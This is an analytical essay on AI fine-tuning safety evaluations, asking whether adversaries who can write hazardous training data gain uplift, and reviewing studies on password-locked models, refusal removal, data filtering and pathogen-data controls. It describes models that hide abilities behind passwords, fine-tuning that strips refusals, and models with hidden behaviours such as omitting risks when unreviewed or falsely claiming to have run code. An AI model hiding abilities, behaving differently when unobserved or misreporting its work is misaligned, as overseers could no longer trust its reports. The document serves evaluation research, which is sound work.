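# Whether an adversary able to write hazardous training data already has the uplift

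## What fine-tuning evaluations measure and who supplies the data

A fine-tuning evaluation is a safety test for AI models. Evaluators train a finished model further on a small dataset about a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, and measure how well it then performs that skill. If the small dataset makes a mediocre model capable, they treat that as a warning about what other people could do with the same model.

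One objection to fine-tuning evaluations is that a person who can write correct answers to hazardous problems for the dataset would seem to know already whatever the trained model could tell them. If so, the test measures the adversary's existing knowledge. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much a model adds to its training data and whether the people who write the data are the ones who later use the model.

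### Two ways to train a model further

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) learned from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), which took 2.1 million hours of chip time. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, adjusting the internal numbers, called weights, that it learned in pretraining. This dataset can be tiny. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same OpenAI model on cybersecurity using 264 practice puzzles.

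The most familiar kind of fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which pair a task with a worked answer for the model to imitate. For example, a demonstration might pair a question about contract law with the reply a good lawyer would give. Whoever writes the demonstration must have an answer to put in it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the demonstrated answer more likely, and with enough examples the model tends to answer new questions in the same manner.

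Reward-based training needs no worked answers. The model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The cybersecurity puzzles suit this well because each one hides a short piece of text, and a program can check whether the model has found it. The people who set up such training need tasks and a way to tell success from failure. They may be unable to solve the tasks themselves, so it is not obvious that whoever supplies the data knows the answers.

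### Why evaluators fine-tune at all

Prompting a model is a simple way to find out what it can do, but the prompts may not reveal all of its abilities. *The Elicitation Game*, which compares methods for surfacing hidden abilities, notes that people have elicited unsuspected abilities from models, in some cases long after release.

To test a method for finding hidden abilities, researchers need a model that they know has one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to make such a model. The researchers fine-tuned language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model the rest of the time. They then tried to restore the abilities without the password, and a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore them fully. These abilities may be easier to restore than naturally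 hidden ones, because the researchers hid them through fine-tuning.

Prompting can also reveal hidden abilities. *The Elicitation Game* introduced a second kind of locked model that better resists attempts to open it, and found that prompting could still bring out the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions. In their own summary, the researchers say fine-tuning works best and putting a few worked examples in the prompt works "okay". This supports fine-tuning as the more thorough check, but it doesn't show that prompting usually misses things.

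A more practical reason to fine-tune is that some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune its open models to get around their refusals or to optimize them directly for harm, and that the company could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI find a flaw in how developers had checked earlier open-weight releases. Those developers reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would use a modified version.

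Open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The lag is longer for cyber skills, at six to seven months, according to the October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. A skill that first appears in a closed model, where the company can monitor how people use it, will therefore probably appear in a downloadable model within a year.

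Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of evaluation, and evaluators use fine-tuning for both. "Human-bounding" work sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying a model or interacting with it. "Generalization-bounding" work sets an upper limit on how dangerously a model might behave because something it meets in use unlocks the behaviour. Where an attacker would find the training examples matters only for human-bounding work, because no adversary writes any data when the concern is what a model does unprompted.

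### Bringing out an ability and putting one in

A fine-tuning evaluation measures a model's teachability, meaning how well it performs a task after fine-tuning on a small dataset. A high score can come from elicitation, where fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had, or from teaching, where it adds knowledge or skill the model lacked.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one matters for safety. Eliciting a latent ability can take very little data and computing power, so someone with few resources may be able to do it. Teaching a new ability presents a higher and more predictable barrier, because the missing information has to come from somewhere. The difference in resources needed can be very large. *Bits That Count*, which tests the distinction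 across several families of models, found that a single example was often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already had the underlying ability.

The scores alone aren't enough to tell which process took place. Donoway and colleagues point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical before training, because the model fails the test either way. In both cases, performance can then improve as the training data grows.

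The training method also doesn't settle whether fine-tuning elicited a capability or created it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, and that reward-based training may only strengthen what the model could already do if it holds the model close to its starting point.

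Refusals are the clearest example of how a score can mislead. On one set of long-form questions about biological risk, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues trained a version that almost never refused. When a score rises from zero after such training, much of the increase can come from the model no longer withholding knowledge it already had. Wallace and colleagues attribute their model's gains in biology partly to fewer refusals and partly to a real increase in ability.

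### Who writes the data

The data author is the person, group or system that produced the training examples. It need not be the one who uses the model, and it need not be human. For one of their cybersecurity experiments, Wallace and colleagues had another AI model attempt the puzzles and kept its successful attempts as demonstrations. People supplied the puzzles and the check, and a machine wrote the answers. (Training on those answers brought no improvement, so the experiment shows that a model can be a data author without showing that it is a useful one.)

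For most of their study, Wallace and colleagues simulate an adversary who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. This adversary can collect data on the harmful skill in question but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate it, the team combined public, in-house and machine-generated data and relied mainly on reward-based training. The resulting models generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the company's "High" danger level.

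In biology, though, OpenAI defines that level as giving "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" who want to create known biological threats, but the data came from a well-equipped company. Wallace and colleagues concede in a footnote that assembling some of the datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has, and they treat their result as a help in estimating the upper bound on the risk from novices.

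That reasoning is sound when the model stays below the threshold. If data that a novice could not assemble fails to push the model over it, the poorer data that a novice could assemble presumably fails too. Had the model crossed the threshold, the inference would have been much weaker. The test would have shown what a capable team can build, but not how a novice could get the data or the finished model. The objection about data authors therefore mainly weakens alarming results. Reassuring results are weaker for a different reason, because the evaluators may not have tried hard enough. Wallace and colleagues describe their own data as relatively small-scale and patchy in the skills it covers.

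### Uplift belongs to a person

Uplift is how much better a given person does with the model than with what they would otherwise have. Evaluators can give a model a teachability score without reference to any user, but to measure uplift they must specify who is using the model and what that person would have done instead.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models because an attacker could already download those. On most of the biology evaluations, some existing model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, so they judged that its release added little. They also warn that if every developer compares a new model only with those already available, a series of releases could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

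Suppose an expert writes a small dataset of demonstrations of a hazardous skill, and someone fine-tunes a model on it. A novice takes a 100-point test of the skill under four conditions, and the expert takes it once, unaided.

| Who takes the test, and with what help | Score |
|---|---|
| Novice, alone | 20 |
| Novice, with the dataset to read | 45 |
| Novice, with the unmodified model | 35 |
| Novice, with the fine-tuned model | 70 |
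| Expert who wrote the dataset, alone | 80 |

The novice scores 50 points higher with the fine-tuned model than with no help. This overstates the uplift for a novice who could get the dataset, because that novice could score 45 just by reading it. The fine-tuned model's uplift for that novice is its 25-point gain over reading the dataset, the best alternative.

A different novice might find the fine-tuned model online without ever seeing its training data. This person's best alternative is the unmodified model, which scores 35, so the uplift is 35 points, though no score in the table changes. A novice with both the dataset and the unmodified model might score above 45, which would shrink the uplift again. Amplification is what the fine-tuned model can do beyond what its dataset or the data's authors could deliver alone, and anyone who wants to measure it has to decide which of these comparisons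 to run.

An expert who scores 80 unaided may gain nothing from a model that lifts a novice to 70. The model could still save the expert time or catch an occasional mistake, but a single score would not show either benefit.

So the objection can hold for the expert who wrote the data but fail for a novice who did not have the capability until the fine-tuned model was available. To conclude from the expert's existing knowledge that the model gives nobody anything new, one must also assume that the person who uses the model is the person who wrote its data.

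## The case that whoever writes the data already has the capability

Nobody appears to have published this objection in full, but remarks in several papers suggest an argument with four steps. As a reconstruction, it goes:

1. To fine-tune a model for a hazardous task, someone must supply correct examples of the task.
2. Anyone who can write correct examples already knows how to do the task.
3. The fine-tuned model therefore gives that person nothing new.
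4. A high score after fine-tuning therefore reflects the dataset and not the model.

Suppose a master locksmith writes 300 worked answers, each explaining how to open a particular lock, and fine-tunes a model on them. The model can now explain how to open those 300 locks, but the locksmith has learned nothing. An evaluator alarmed by the model's score is reacting to skill the locksmith already had.

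The argument works here because the locksmith wrote every answer and the test covers only those locks. In other cases, each step can fail. Reward-based training doesn't need written answers, and a person can collect correct examples without being able to write them. If the model can open a lock that wasn't in the dataset, even the locksmith may learn something from it. The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a person can know everything a model knows without having taught it.

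### Three claims in one argument

The argument runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- **No uplift:** the person who wrote the data gains nothing from the finished model.
- **Credit:** the score after fine-tuning comes from the data and not from the model.
- **Stand-in:** the experts who write data for evaluators are a poor substitute for a novice adversary.

Each claim can be true when the others are false. Suppose a locksmith writes only five examples to train a model that was pretrained on thousands of lock manuals, and the model answers questions about 300 locks. The locksmith could have answered them all, so there is no uplift, but most of the model's ability to answer them came from pretraining.

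Suppose an office clerk copies out the manuals for 300 locks without reading them, and a model learns everything it knows about locks from those copies. The clerk still gains something from the model, despite having written the data, because answering a question now takes a minute instead of a search through thousands of pages.

When an expert writes the training data for a test, the expert stands in for an adversary who may be unable to write even five such examples. In that case, the test overstates what the adversary could do without expert help, however much the model contributed. But if the examples are on a public website, the adversary can download them, and it no longer matters that an expert wrote them.

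The credit claim has the clearest published support. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) study unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Evaluators often test it by fine-tuning the model again to see whether the knowledge comes back. Feng and colleagues argue that some of these tests re-teach the model the material they are supposed to check for. OpenAI's footnote about the expertise behind its datasets supports the stand-in claim. The no-uplift claim seems to have no published defense, perhaps because it looks too obvious to need one.

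### When a training set is a dictionary

Researchers faced a similar problem with prompts before anyone applied it to training data. If a long enough prompt can contain the answers, a model's success may show nothing about the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* says a model has a capability if it shows it in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. In the paper's example, a test of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not.

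This definition is limited to what people could exploit by prompting a model, and leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. Extending it to fine-tuning requires deciding which training sets count as dictionaries. A simple answer is any training set that would let a person pass the test by looking up the answers in it.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) applies much the same rule to tests of unlearning. It assumes that the data used to revive a model's knowledge gives no direct information about the test questions. If the model then answers correctly, the knowledge was probably still there.

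Feng and colleagues cite a clear case of a model recovering answers that its fine-tuning data could not have supplied. After unlearning, the model answered 29.9% of a set of biology questions correctly. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on five samples of text that the unlearning was not meant to remove. Its score rose to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had reached before unlearning. Five samples cannot hold the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the model must have kept most of the knowledge.

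Checking for overlap is not enough, because a score can rise even when neither the data nor the model contains relevant knowledge. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors and tested it on held-out questions about other fictitious authors. These people were invented after the model's release, so it could not have known anything about them, yet its accuracy improved significantly. The researchers attributed the gain to accidental patterns in the questions, which the model could learn from the training set and use on the test.

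They also calculated how little text could, in principle, hold an answer key. Picking one of four options takes two bits of information, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. An earlier experiment had reached about 55% accuracy on a test of nearly 1,300 questions by adding to each prompt a string of 100 tokens that a computer had optimized to draw out the answers. Encoding that many correct answers takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000 and could carry about 15 bits, so the string could hold about 1,500 bits.

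This shows that the string could have held the answers, but not that it did. The earlier researchers had optimized it on fewer than ten questions. To see whether answers could leak through such a string, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a model on the test, used the copy to optimize a string, and gave that string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, though the string may only have made the model better at multiple-choice questions. In another of their experiments, a similar string brought accuracy to 53.9% when the model picked a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer.

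Almost any fine-tuning set is longer than 100 tokens, so evaluators can't rule out that it contains a dictionary just because it is small. They have to check its contents, which is harder for worked answers than for vocabulary. A dictionary entry for one French word doesn't help translate the next, but a worked answer to one problem may contain a method that solves many others. A set of worked answers can therefore supply much of the capability without containing a single test answer.

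| Training set | Does it hold the answers? | Likely source of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Text on unrelated subjects | No | Knowledge the model already had |
| Questions in the test's format on other subjects | No, but it may reveal patterns in the test | Better test-taking, or knowledge the model already had |
| Worked answers to similar problems | Partly, because the methods carry over | Both the data and the model |
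| The documents behind the test questions | Yes | The data, if the model absorbed it |

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators put as little information as possible into the model and disclose an "injection budget", a measured limit on that information. This is good advice for testing whether a model retains some knowledge, but it suits a risk evaluation less well, because an adversary has no reason to keep the data small. If a dictionary is easy to get, a model trained on it may still be dangerous, even though the dictionary supplied most of what is in its answers.

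### Models that never read the material

The best language-model evidence for the objection comes from an experiment that kept hazardous material out of some models' training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and 550 billion tokens of training text. One model trained on the whole collection. Others trained on versions without text about "biothreat proxy" topics, which are close to what a weapons-maker would need to know but fairly harmless in themselves. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training.

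The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about these topics. They first dropped 405 questions because three other models had all picked the right answer without seeing the question. They also used a harder format, in which the model judged each answer separately instead of comparing the options. Random guessing would score 25% in either format.

| Model | Multiple choice | Answers judged separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
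|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strict filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |

In the harder format the filtered model did no better than chance, and its general ability barely changed.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific papers about the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods, which developers apply after pretraining. By comparison, a few demonstrations had often been enough to unlock the password-locked models.

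The team also fine-tuned the models on unrelated text from Wikipedia. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles a forbidden topic, quickly lost their protection, which showed that they still contained the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change, which suggests that they had no such knowledge for the training to bring out.

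This supports the first step of the objection, that when a model lacks the knowledge, someone has to supply it in large amounts. But WMDP-Bio's questions came from the same collection of papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The training set therefore covered the material being tested, and the filtered models still struggled to learn from it. This counts against the claim that the data alone deserves credit for the score, because if it did, the models' earlier training would have made no difference.

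O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of the papers. The filtered models did much better when the prompt included the relevant summary, and both filtered and unfiltered models then performed well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the summary, but no defence worked when the team combined fine-tuning with the summary in the prompt.

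This open-book test supports the no-uplift claim better than the fine-tuning does. The team designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert with the summary and hard for one without it, so someone who already has the right summary gains little from a model that can also read it. A model with a search tool could help someone who doesn't know which paper to look for, but the experiment didn't test that because the team supplied the passage.

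There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. In another experiment, the team rewrote the papers to contain false biology and mixed them into the models' training. Scores often went up, even though false information should not teach a model correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the questions. The models were also small, trained on far less text than gpt-oss-120b, and tested on facts, not on whether they could help someone carry out a task. A larger model might work out some of the missing material from the rest of its training.

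### If data is the scarce ingredient

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is not much. An adversary who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that collecting high-quality data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. A dataset with actually dangerous content may be even harder to make. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the effect of training on it.

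The choice of data did matter. Training on the collected papers raised scores more than the same amount of training on 80,000 documents that the filter had flagged as especially relevant. Part of that advantage presumably arose because the benchmark's writers had based the test questions on those papers.

These costs support the stand-in claim, since a novice may have neither the money nor the experts. They give weaker support to the no-uplift claim, because the fine-tuning papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and a person can download 24,453 papers without understanding them.

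If hazardous data is hard to get and the rest of the process takes few resources, it makes sense to control the data. The idea that scarce data limits the danger dates back to at least 2024, when Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported that experts at OpenAI, the research organization RAND and elsewhere saw no added bioweapon risk from the language models of the time, partly because there was too little data to train them on.

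By 2026 several groups had proposed ways to keep the most dangerous data scarce. After a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI models trained on biological data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues took up the call in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026).

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for controlling access to pathogen data, with five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Each higher level covers data more likely to teach a model what makes a virus dangerous, and level 4 is for data on virus variants more dangerous than the known natural ones. The controls get stricter with each level, from managed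 access at level 1, through identity checks and approval of each use, to advance screening at level 4. At the top two levels, scientists would work on the data inside a secure computing system, where they could run their own code but not download the records.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. They would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a serious outbreak.

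Bloomfield and colleagues write that if researchers control the data an adversary would need for fine-tuning, that "lessens concerns about releasing models openly". They don't argue that people who have the data would learn nothing from a model. They would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of models trained on high-hazard data, which makes sense only if people who never had the data could use a model to get what it learned.

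The proposal also assumes that a model's capabilities stay close to the information in its training data, which its authors say needs testing. They expect laboratory measurements of what a virus does to be especially important, but acknowledge that several models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If models can learn enough from large amounts of less sensitive data, the levels would need revising. The case for controlling data therefore weakens as models become able to do more beyond their training set.

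The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that developers cannot identify in advance which data points to leave out to prevent risky predictions while still allowing useful ones. The main option is to exclude large swaths of data. Excluding data also achieves little if users can still obtain it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that users have already fine-tuned one biological sequence model on the viral data missing from its training.

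A different approach is to control the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data proposal with a January 2026 report from the biosecurity programme of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI proposes restricting access to biological AI tools according to each tool's risk. The two approaches can work together, but which one matters more depends partly on the credit claim. Guarding the data makes more sense if it supplies most of the capability, but controlling a small dataset will not help much if the model does.

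None of these controls was standard practice in autumn 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published that September, still described the data levels as a proposal. The controls also fit biological models better than language models, because the restricted levels cover laboratory and sequence data, which someone has to produce and store. An expert can write worked answers for a language model from memory, and papers like those O'Brien and colleagues used are already public.

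## The case that the model supplies most of the capability

The locksmith's five examples worked because the model could draw on the lock manuals from its pretraining. The first main reply to the objection is that, more generally, a few examples can bring out an ability that the examples themselves don't contain. A small dataset might then make a mediocre model capable even though the dataset's author supplied very little of the capability.

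### Selecting a procedure and spelling one out

Information theory can quantify the difference. Each bit halves a list of equally likely options. If a model already represents 1,024 equally likely procedures, telling it which one to use takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 options to one.

Now suppose the model doesn't represent the procedure at all. Someone has to spell it out. If the description runs to 3,000 characters, and each character carries about one bit, that takes about 3,000 bits, or 300 times as much information. (One bit per character is an assumption. It is low because spelling and grammar make most letters in English easy to predict.)

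Selecting a procedure from a longer list takes only slightly more information. Doubling the number of procedures adds one bit, so picking one of a million takes about 20 bits. A long procedure takes no more bits to select than a short one, though it takes more to write out.

Both bit counts follow from one formula. If a model gives something a probability of *p*, specifying it takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Each of 1,024 equally likely procedures has a probability of 1/1,024, so specifying one takes 10 bits. A model that has learned English but not the procedure would give the correct description a probability of about 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰, so specifying it takes about 3,000 bits. Many real cases must lie between these two. A model that gives the right procedure a one-in-a-billion chance needs about 30 bits, so by this measure ability is a matter of degree.

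### How much one example can tell a learner

Donoway and colleagues use a simple model of learning, which they call hypothesis collapse, to explain how a single example can be enough to select the right rule. A learner is considering *m* rules for answering questions and thinks them all equally likely. It then sees one question with its correct answer, which only one of the rules would have produced, so it now knows which rule to use.

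Before seeing the answer, the learner gave it a probability of 1/*m*, because only one of *m* equally likely rules predicted it. The answer therefore carried log₂ *m* bits, the amount needed to pick out one rule. With 1,024 rules, that is 10 bits.

The formal version in the paper has a flaw. It assumes that exactly one rule gives the observed answer and that the rules divide evenly among all the possible answers. If there are *m* rules and *k* possible answers, the even division means that *m*/*k* rules give each answer, so *m*/*k* must equal 1 and *m* must equal *k*. According to the proposition, the example contributes log *k* bits while the learner's knowledge of the rule improves by log *m* bits. When *m* equals *k*, there is no gap between these amounts.

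This matters most for yes-or-no answers. If half of 1,024 possible rules predict "yes" and half predict "no", one answer leaves 512 of them and carries one bit. The learner needs ten well-chosen questions to find the rule. A single "yes" can identify the rule only if the other 1,023 rules all predict "no". That "yes" would carry 10 bits, but the learner should expect it only once in 1,024 tries. Averaged over both outcomes, the answer carries about 0.01 bits.

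The average information an answer gives about the rule can't exceed the uncertainty about the answer itself. Donoway and colleagues' further claim, that this average can reach log *m* even when there is little such uncertainty, therefore cannot be right.

The selection argument still holds after these corrections, but it is much stronger for long answers than for short ones. At the rate assumed above, a worked solution of 300 characters could carry about 300 bits, which is more than enough to pick one procedure out of a million. A choice between four letters carries at most two bits on average.

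### Hiding abilities behind a password

Password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, are a test of the selection argument. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made them from strong models of about seven billion parameters in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

They did this for four main tasks:

| Task | Number of problems | Strong model | Weak model it learned to imitate | Source of good demonstrations |
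|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Maths problems | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations of mistakes it had inserted |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The answer key |

The researchers then tried to unlock each model without the password. They used separate sets of problems for locking, unlocking and testing, so no demonstration came from a test problem. They measured how much ability there was to recover by scoring the locked model with the password.

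### Unlocking with demonstrations

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice letter and harder to memorize, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

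Training on enough good demonstrations brought most of the models close to their scores with the password, but scores for explaining mistakes in code stayed well below that level. The researchers had trained the strong model for that task with a method that produced better explanations than the demonstrations did, so imitating the demonstrations probably could not restore its full ability.

Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, recovered only part of the hidden performance. The unlocked models did better than Llama-7B, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization, but often fell far short of what they could do with the password. The researchers took this as a warning about evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the demonstrations are too weak, the evaluation can miss much of what the model can do.

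The strongest evidence for selection came from training on one subject and testing on others. After training on 512 demonstrations from a single branch of maths, such as algebra, the model did about as well across the branches as after training on all of them. Demonstrations at one level of difficulty also restored performance at other levels. In a model the researchers had locked on both code and maths, demonstrations of one helped unlock the other. Worked algebra problems don't contain methods for geometry, so the model must have supplied those itself.

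Results on the multiple-choice questions varied more between subjects. Transfer still occurred when each subject had its own password, although those locks hid the abilities less well. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had not locked were not very effective.

One check suggests that a little of the recovery did not depend on good demonstrations. Training the locked models on a few of the weak model's own poor answers raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, possibly because the extra training disturbed the lock. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations, so it can't explain the main result.

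These experiments support the view that the model supplies most of the capability, but they do little to show that the data's author would gain anything. GPT-4 wrote the coding demonstrations, and the researchers had kept only problems that GPT-4 could solve, so it could already do everything the unlocked model could do on that test. In the Llama-7B experiment, however, the trained model outperformed the data's author.

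### Unlocking with scores alone

The researchers also tried to unlock the models without good demonstrations, using only a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. In one method, called expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on 64 of its best answers. They repeated this 50 times, which meant checking 32,000 answers.

For writing code and explaining mistakes, this recovered most of the hidden performance if the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start with. It worked less well for maths because Pythia-1B is very bad at maths, so a model that had learned to imitate it rarely produced a correct solution for the scoring to reward. A model locked to produce random text gave almost nothing useful to reward.

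Scoring can only select among the answers a model produces, while a demonstration can show the model an answer it would almost never have tried. This helps explain why one demonstration could achieve what otherwise took thousands of checked answers. Someone who can recognize a good answer but can't write one may still succeed by scoring the model's answers, but only if the model sometimes gets the task right.

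### What planted abilities leave open

Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways a locked ability may differ from a naturally hidden one. They had recently trained the models to do the tasks well whenever the password appeared, so the good performance may have been unusually easy to restore. The lock may also depend on a much simpler rule than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model.

To check whether fine-tuning made the locks artificially weak, the researchers trained small models, with 18 million parameters, from scratch with the lock already in place. These models learned to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. They could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many demonstrations as it did for models locked after training. This makes it less likely that the main result came only from a weak lock, although the task was far simpler than writing code.

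The design is a bigger limitation, because the researchers made sure that every model had the ability before they hid it. Their results therefore show how little data it can take to recover an ability, but not how much it takes to give a model an ability it lacks.

### How small a change is enough

Later studies measured how little had to change to improve ordinary models with no lock. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

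In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7.6 billion parameters, and added an adjustment controlled by 13 trainable numbers. Training these numbers with rewards raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Training them on demonstrations raised it only to 83%.

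Each number took up two bytes, so everything the model learned had to fit into 26 bytes, or 208 bits. At one bit per character, that is enough for two or three sentences of English. A course in arithmetic would not fit in that space, so the model must have supplied nearly all of the skill.

Morris and colleagues suggest that rewards worked better than demonstrations because a score indicates only whether the answer is right. A demonstration also has a particular wording and layout, and the model uses some of its limited capacity to learn them. The rewards still required a correct final answer to each problem, but nobody had to write out the working.

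The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain. A table elsewhere in the same paper gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%, a figure from another study, which would make the gain much smaller. The Qwen models may also have seen similar problems during pretraining. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six sets of maths problems, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. However, the scores for the untrained and fully trained models again came from the other study.

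Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a more general measure. The hypothesis, proposed in 2023, is that a language model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training mostly teaches it how to present its answers. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving over a large amount of further training.

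To make the dispute measurable, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. They measure the information a model contains about the task by how much shorter the program can be when it has access to the model's weights. Any training data or weight changes inside the program count towards its length. No method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the team can only give upper limits on these lengths.

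One study found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes got strong performance from models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters on some of its tasks, which covered maths, translation and following instructions. Such a program is tiny beside the models, but 151 kilobytes is about 1.2 million bits, enough to hold a book of 1.2 million characters at one bit per character. The 26-byte result is better evidence that a program selects abilities the model already has, because 26 bytes is too short to contain a complete procedure.

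Their results also suggest that pretraining doesn't supply everything. Models straight from pretraining could reach strong scores, but getting the best from them typically took megabytes to gigabytes of added information. After the developers trained the models further, much shorter programs were enough to reach the same scores. Some of the capability an adversary finds ready to use in a downloaded model may therefore come from the developer's later training. The adversary didn't have to supply that capability, whether it came from pretraining or later training.

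Another way to separate the model's contribution from the data's is to train two models on the same examples. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with five pairs of models. Only one model in each pair had a hidden bad behaviour, such as leaving out obvious risks when the prompt suggested that nobody would review its answer. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two.

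The team then trained both models in each of the five pairs on 450 examples of the habit, adjusting only 5% of their parameters. In every pair, the model that already had the habit learned it faster. Both models saw the same examples, so the difference had to come from the models. When the team allowed too many parameters to change, the difference faded, because either model could then learn the habit from the data.

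A similar result appeared for a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of this. Training only 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model produced 64% as much of the behavior as training the whole add-on. For two habits that an earlier search had not found in the model, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Hazardous skills differ from these habits because a model may be able to behave badly without being inclined to, but it may not know how to do a hazardous task.

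Donoway and colleagues report an experiment that comes closer to testing skills. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, it needed about 10 to 100 times less information from later training on a related task. *Bits That Count* reports a similar gap of orders of magnitude between eliciting a capability and teaching one, across arithmetic, science questions and other tasks.

### Why the objection survives for teaching

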